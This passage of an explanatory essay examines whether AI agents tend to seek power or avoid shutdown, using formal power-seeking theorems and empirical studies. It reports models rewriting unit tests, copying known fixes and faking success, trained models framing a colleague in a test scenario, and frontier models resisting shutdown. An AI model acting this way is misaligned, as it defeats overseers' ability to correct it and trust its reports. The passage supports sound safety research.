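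A designer can create a large number of states with very little memory, which weakens another possible reply from defenders, that the world outside is much bigger than any Dreamland a designer could build. A 301-bit memory takes up less than 40 bytes and has twice as many settings as there are combinations of 300 open and closed doors. Letting the robot choose among these settings forever after shutting down would reverse the count, but it would not change which route is optimal if the reward code gives every setting the same reward as ordinary shutdown.

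The second reply seems right for a designer who can read the code. States that the code does not distinguish should count as one, both inside and outside Dreamland. If the warehouse robot's code rewards only reaching the goal, most of the 10⁹⁰ combinations of doors differ in ways that do not affect the reward, so the number of states on each side is poor evidence about which side is better.

The count can also change even when the agent gains no new options. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps. Pressing the first button at the first step shuts it down, and any later presses have no effect. If the reward depends only on the agent's effects on the world, shutting down leads to one outcome and carrying on leads to 512, so at least 512 out of every 513 permutations favour carrying on, if ties count as favouring it. But suppose a log records every press, including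 those after shutdown, and the reward can depend on the log. Each first choice then leads to 512 outcomes, and every orbit splits evenly. The designer can tell which count applies by checking whether the reward code uses the log.

### Gallow on random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also studied agents with randomly chosen desires. He found biases in their choices but no guarantees. According to Thorstad, one of these biases is towards keeping options open. Agents would be somewhat more likely to choose an action that leaves more choices for later, but many would still choose otherwise. In the example with the five places to stay, two-fifths of agents would go left when all the rewards differ.

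Gallow also doubts that this bias leads to seeking power over people. Disempowering humanity might close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. And an agent that tends to keep an option available does not necessarily try to maximize the chance of keeping it. A designer who relied on the bias would need a separate reason to think that interfering with the supervisor preserves the options that matter to the robot's reward.

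As Tarsney reports, Gallow adds that one can define power so that it is always worth having, for instance as the ability to pursue one's own ends without giving anything up. The claim that agents want power is then true by definition and uninteresting.

### When options can be ranked without knowing the goal

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and also predict, in every case where one option ranks higher, that a random agent is more likely to choose it. His proof uses two kinds of influence over a lottery. With four possible outcomes, it works like this:

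- Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each.
- Option B lets the agent raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three then have a probability of 1/6 each.

| Agent's utilities | Best result from A | Best result from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other three | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

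The first agent is satisfied with every outcome but one, and it chooses A for protection against that one. The second is satisfied with only one outcome, so it chooses B for a better chance of getting it. These choices don't depend on which outcome is the unusual one, so all four members of the first orbit choose A and all four members of the second choose B. Someone who knows nothing about the goal can't say which option is more likely to be chosen, but the designer can tell which case applies from the list of utilities, without knowing which outcome has which utility.

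Real choices often involve such trade-offs. A robot might have to choose between a route that makes a crash impossible and one that makes a record time more likely. POWER assigns a number to every situation, but seeking it can be suboptimal for most reward functions.

Tarsney's ranking becomes more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent in his model values it at least as highly as any other situation, because it lets the agent bring about its favourite outcome, and near-absolute power is almost as valuable. He thinks the ranking may predict little in a world with many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power and attempts are risky.

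This result is more useful to our designer than a claim about most rewards. It holds for every utility function, including the one in the code, so the designer does not have to assume that the reward is typical. A related result also avoids that assumption: every agent with any preferences at all strictly prefers an option that expands its set of lotteries in every direction.

The designer still has to consider what the agent could lose by trying to gain power and failing. Suppose the reward is scaled so that the best possible outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. An agent can take a safe plan worth v, or try to gain absolute power, which leads to the best outcome if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. The attempt is better only if its chance of success is above v. An agent with a 40% chance should try if the safe plan is worth 0.3, but even a 97% chance is not enough if the safe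 plan is worth 0.98. The designer can often find a lower limit for v by working out what one simple, safe plan achieves, which is much easier than finding the best plan.

Tarsney also applies his framework to survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. He assumes, as an idealisation, that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival is never worse than destruction. But this assumption fails if the reward function treats shutting down and standing idle differently. Under Thorstad's earlier reward function, which gives 3 for shutdown, standing idle for any length of time is worse than being off.

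The same applies to guardrails. Tarsney suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be averse to seeking power as attracted to it. A designer who has penalised blocking the off switch knows that the two are not equally likely for this agent, although the penalty may be too small to prevent this.

### A starting guess and the evidence that should replace it

The orbit count gives a fair starting guess when the designer knows what the agent can do but not how the reward treats the relevant states. This could happen even with readable code, as in LeCun's robot-planning example, where the cost depends on how a neural network represents each situation. If two rooms look alike to the designer, who doesn't know how the network represents them, the designer has no reason to expect either to have the lower cost. But if one room has more distinct places to stay,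 it is reasonable to lean towards predicting that the agent will end up there.

A designer can test whether the count is appropriate by asking whether, before any calculation, the reward function produced by the proof's swap would have seemed as likely as the real one. This may be true when the swap is between two similar rooms scored by the same network. It is usually false when the swap is between Shutdown and a room, because most programs handle shutdown separately, for example by adding no further rewards or by giving a fixed reward that the designer chose. The count is therefore weakest as evidence for comparing Shutdown with a room, which is the comparison that matters most for safety.

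The designer can find better evidence in the code within a few minutes by comparing the reward for shutdown with the highest reward available elsewhere, and checking whether ordinary steps earn a bonus or a penalty. In Pac-Man, for example, only a living player can score points. This is a much better reason to expect a good player to avoid the ghost than the number of places a living player can end up. A large enough penalty for each step would reverse that expectation, as in the earlier examples. Turner mentions an agent that learned to die on purpose before reaching a level where points were initially harder to get.

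Whenever bounds show which of the two values is larger, they should completely replace the guess. For the robot that earned at least 13 by leaving its switch alone and at most 10 by disabling it, the share of permutations that favour disabling the switch is irrelevant.

If the bounds overlap, smaller versions of the same problem are a better guide than permutations of the reward. Suppose the designer generates 200 warehouses with ten doors each, solves them all with the real reward code, and finds that the optimal robot disables its switch in 12 of them. The resulting estimate of 6% for similar ten-door warehouses is based on the right reward, whereas the orbit share is based almost entirely on wrong ones. The designer should still check how the figure changes with the number of doors. If it rises to 11% with twelve doors and 19% with fourteen, the designer can't assume 6% for the warehouse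 with 300.

Even a low estimated probability of power-seeking may be too high to justify running an agent. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. If an agent could do irreversible harm, a designer might reasonably refuse to run it even if the chance were 6%.

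## When the known reward trained the agent

So far, the warehouse robot has chosen its route by searching for the plan that scores best under the reward in its code. The designer could instead use that reward to train a neural network to control the robot. After training, the robot runs only the network, so the designer could delete the reward code without changing what the robot does.

The designer can still compute the optimal policy for this reward in the warehouse and find that it disables the off switch. The designer can use that result to predict what a planning robot will do, but it applies to a trained robot only if training produced an optimal policy, which it may not have.

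### How training uses the reward

Policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of training methods, work by trial and error. The network gives each available action a probability, and the robot picks an action at random according to those probabilities. After a run, the training program compares the reward with what the robot usually gets. It then adjusts the network so that the actions in that run become more likely in similar situations if the reward was higher than usual, and less likely if it was lower.

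Such a program can directly reinforce only what the robot has tried. In the twelve-state warehouse, disabling the switch is worth 42 and the direct route is worth 20.5. Suppose an untrained network completes the detour over the button in one run out of 10,000, and this chance stays about the same for 1,000 training runs. The robot then has about a 90% chance of never completing the detour in those runs. In that case, it would learn the direct route even though disabling the switch is optimal under the reward function.

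In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a trained agent will generally not have reward as its main goal. By his test, an agent has that goal if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. The robot may later work out that the button delivers the reward, but no press has strengthened a decision to pursue the button, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it.

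He contrasts this with value iteration. If a drug on the other side of the world carried a huge reward, value iteration would include that reward in its calculation, and the agent would set off to get the drug. An agent that learns from its own experience may never try it.

One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that heads for red objects gets as much reward as one that heads for the goal.

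Turner later limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. He accepts that AIXI maximises reward. He had not analysed what changes when training starts from a language model, which may have learned about rewards from text before it receives any.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives an example from the video game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

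The reward was correct. A planning agent with the same reward and an accurate model of the game would have gone to the coin wherever it was. But in training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had earned exactly the same reward, so the training data didn't favour either goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training feedback was correct.

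### Counting the goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar use the power-seeking theorems to study how a trained agent will respond to shutdown. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they treat as a reward function that may differ from the training reward. A goal is training-compatible if the trained agent always acts optimally for that goal in the states it visited during training.

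They then place the agent in a new state. One action leads to a terminal shutdown state, and the others lead to more new states, some of which the agent can revisit forever. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they count the reward for the shutdown state only once, when the agent enters it.

Let x be one of the revisitable states, and let V be the expected number of visits to x, with later visits discounted. Then

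- value of shutting down = γ × (reward for shutdown)
- value of repeatedly visiting x ≥ γ × V × (reward at x)

Suppose the robot moves to a new building where it can shut down or go to a charging bay one step away and stay there. With γ = 0.9, V is 10. If a goal gives 30 for shutdown and 2 per step at the bay, shutting down is worth 27 and the bay is worth 18. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth 1.8 and the bay worth 270. The swap changes the choice from shutdown to the bay like this whenever V is above 1 and the two rewards differ. V is above 1 at any γ above 0 if the bay is one step away, but only at γ above about 0.82 if it is ten steps away.

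Krakovna and Kramar reason that the swapped goal is also training-compatible, because it changes rewards only in states that the agent never visited. This is right if the agent could not reach those states during training. If it could, a reward worth 270 there might have made its training behaviour suboptimal.

If V is above 1 for n revisitable states, there are n swaps of this kind. Turner and Tadepalli's result on retargetable decision rules then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown, counting ties as before. With nine charging bays, the share is at least 90%. Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this conclusion:

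- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random draw from the compatible goals, all of them equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The swap can fail if rewards are negative. Suppose a goal gives −1 for shutdown and −2 per step at the bay. Shutting down is better both before and after the swap, because when γ is 0.9, a single penalty of 2 is smaller than the discounted total of a penalty of 1 at every step.

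The designer in this theorem knows the training reward exactly, but the counting argument still applies. It counts goals that the network might have learned, and the training reward does not reveal which one it did learn. Suppose the training code includes a line that gives a reward of 1,000 for shutting down in the new building. A planning robot would take that line into account. But if the trained robot never visited the building during training, the line never ran, and the network would be the same without it. The stability theorem for known rewards does not help either, because it requires knowing the goal that the agent is actually pursuing, which nobody wrote down.

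### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

Thorstad rejects the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal. He appeals to what an agent has already learned, as he does in his example of robbing an old lady. Most people who found an unattended pet albino snake would not steal it, even if they had never faced that situation, because they have learned that theft is wrong.

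Thorstad argues that today's leading AI systems also learn features of situations and respond to those features in new cases. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to comply with shutdown requests may comply with an unfamiliar one.

This objection removes the swap from the formal argument. Suppose the robot obeyed 200 stop requests in the old warehouse, and its learned goal assigns a single value to obeying a stop request in any building. Swapping that value with the one for charging bays would change the goal in every building, not just the new one. Those 200 acts of obedience would then be suboptimal, so the new goal would no longer be training-compatible.

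By 2023, Turner considered his own theorems correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, since real policies are not optimal and reward functions are not goals. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, describes the two main papers as "irrelevant counting arguments". He quotes a parallel by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are about 20,000 possible sums, so a function chosen at random from those that fit the training examples would almost always get a new problem wrong, yet real networks learn to add. A better count would weight each function by how many settings of the network produce it, but Turner thinks nobody understands networks well enough to do this. His criticism excludes systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents.

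These objections are convincing against treating n/(n + 1) as a probability. They do not show that the agent will learn the intended goal, because several features can fit the same training. The CoinRun agent did generalise from a feature of the game, but it was an unintended one, the end of the level. If every stop request in the old warehouse came after the robot had finished its work, "stop when asked" and "stop when the work is done" would both fit. The two rules would lead to different behaviour the first time someone tried to stop the robot halfway through a job.

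Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, and supports adding more. Tarsney identifies a related premise in the argument for catastrophic risk, which is that if agents tend to pursue some goal by default, it is hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency. How often training produces an unintended goal is an empirical question, and some of the best evidence comes from language models whose training reward is a program.

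### Models trained to pass tests

A unit test is a short program that checks whether a piece of code gives the right output. Developers often reward language models for passing such tests, and anyone with the test file can read exactly what earns the reward.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models the arithmetic puzzle of combining numbers to reach a target. The models could change both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test. The reward depended on whether the test passed and on a basic formatting check. The researchers separately recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle, but did not use this in training.

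A planning agent that can solve 70% of the puzzles earns an average reward of 0.7 by working honestly, but it earns 1 every time if it rewrites the test to always pass. Tampering is therefore optimal for any agent that sometimes fails. Yet of eight models trained directly on this reward, only two learned to tamper, and the other six got better at solving the puzzles.

Khalifa and colleagues also trained models to imitate 15,599 answers from a stronger model before training them with the same reward as before. They kept only answers that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these had passed by tampering. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the six models that had not tampered earlier, now tampered in 96% of its answers. Llama3.1-8B still almost never tampered. When the researchers removed the tampering examples and repeated the process with the Qwen model, tampering stayed near zero and the model solved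 about 78% of the puzzles.

All these runs used the same reward code, but the models learned different things from it depending on what they were already inclined to try, as one would expect if reward strengthens existing behaviour. The form of tampering also varied. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to tamper without any examples, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

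Some of this behaviour carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues used another model to judge which solutions that passed the visible tests were exploiting them. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share judged to be exploiting the tests rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. The main exploit was copying the expected answers into the code, which the puzzles had not taught. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after training on examples of exploits, Qwen models used unfamiliar exploits more often only when asked to, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

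A designer who has read the test can also miss ways of passing it. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding models that looked up the official fix in a project's version history and copied it. The developers then removed the history and other copies of the solution from the environment.

### Behaviour that the reward never scored

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. By the end of training, models that had learned to exploit the tests did so almost 100% of the time. They also scored higher on a combined measure of misbehaviour in unrelated scenarios. In one scenario, a trading assistant learns that it will gain influence if another human colleague breaks the rules, and has a chance to frame someone.

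Framing a colleague for influence is a clear case of power-seeking, but a calculation from the training reward would not predict it. That reward depends only on programming tests, so it gives the same score to every outcome in the trading scenario. An agent that maximised it would have no preference among those outcomes.

Jose and Stastny then repeated the training with the same reward but a different prompt, which told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to exploit the tests, but their scores for other misbehaviour were close to those of models that had never learned to exploit them. A designer who had only the reward code could not have distinguished the models trained with the new prompt from those trained with the original one.

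Training runs with the same settings can also give different results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained models on documents describing exploits and then rewarded them for passing exploitable tests. Two runs of Olmo 7B led to framing rates of 65% and 39%. Exploiting the tests may not have caused all of the misbehaviour, since Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour in a comparison run where it could not exploit them. Golechha and colleagues found that, across models, exploiting tests did not consistently lead to wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny report that the team also saw no measurable benefit from prompts that permit exploits.

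*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to exploit unit tests became more deceptive about tools during training, while a comparison model became less deceptive. But in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of exploitable programming tasks and found essentially no wider misbehaviour, even though both models learned to exploit the tasks frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before starting, and in some tasks it replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success.

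Yudelson and Ivanov's results also bear on Turner's claim that trained agents will not mainly pursue reward. In a maze task, the models could have searched for the file that defined the reward and exploited it. They did exploit it the few times they found it, but they often didn't look very hard. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. However, both models sought reward more often than before training, and longer or better training might have made this more consistent.

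### Calculating before training, testing afterwards

Solving for the optimal policy before training is still useful because it identifies behaviour that training will reinforce if the model ever tries it. In the puzzle environment, it would show that editing the test always earns the full reward. The designer could then make the test file read-only or penalise changes to it.

Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties of up to 0.75. With the largest penalty, an honest solution earns 1 and tampering earns 0.25, so a planning agent would honestly solve every puzzle it could and tamper with the rest, where it would otherwise earn nothing. The trained model's tampering fell below 20%. The share of its HumanEval solutions that were exploitative also fell, from 38% to 15%, although the penalty had applied only to the puzzles.

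After training, the designer has to test the agent itself. Thorstad reports that when Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models, GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to allow shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, without further training.
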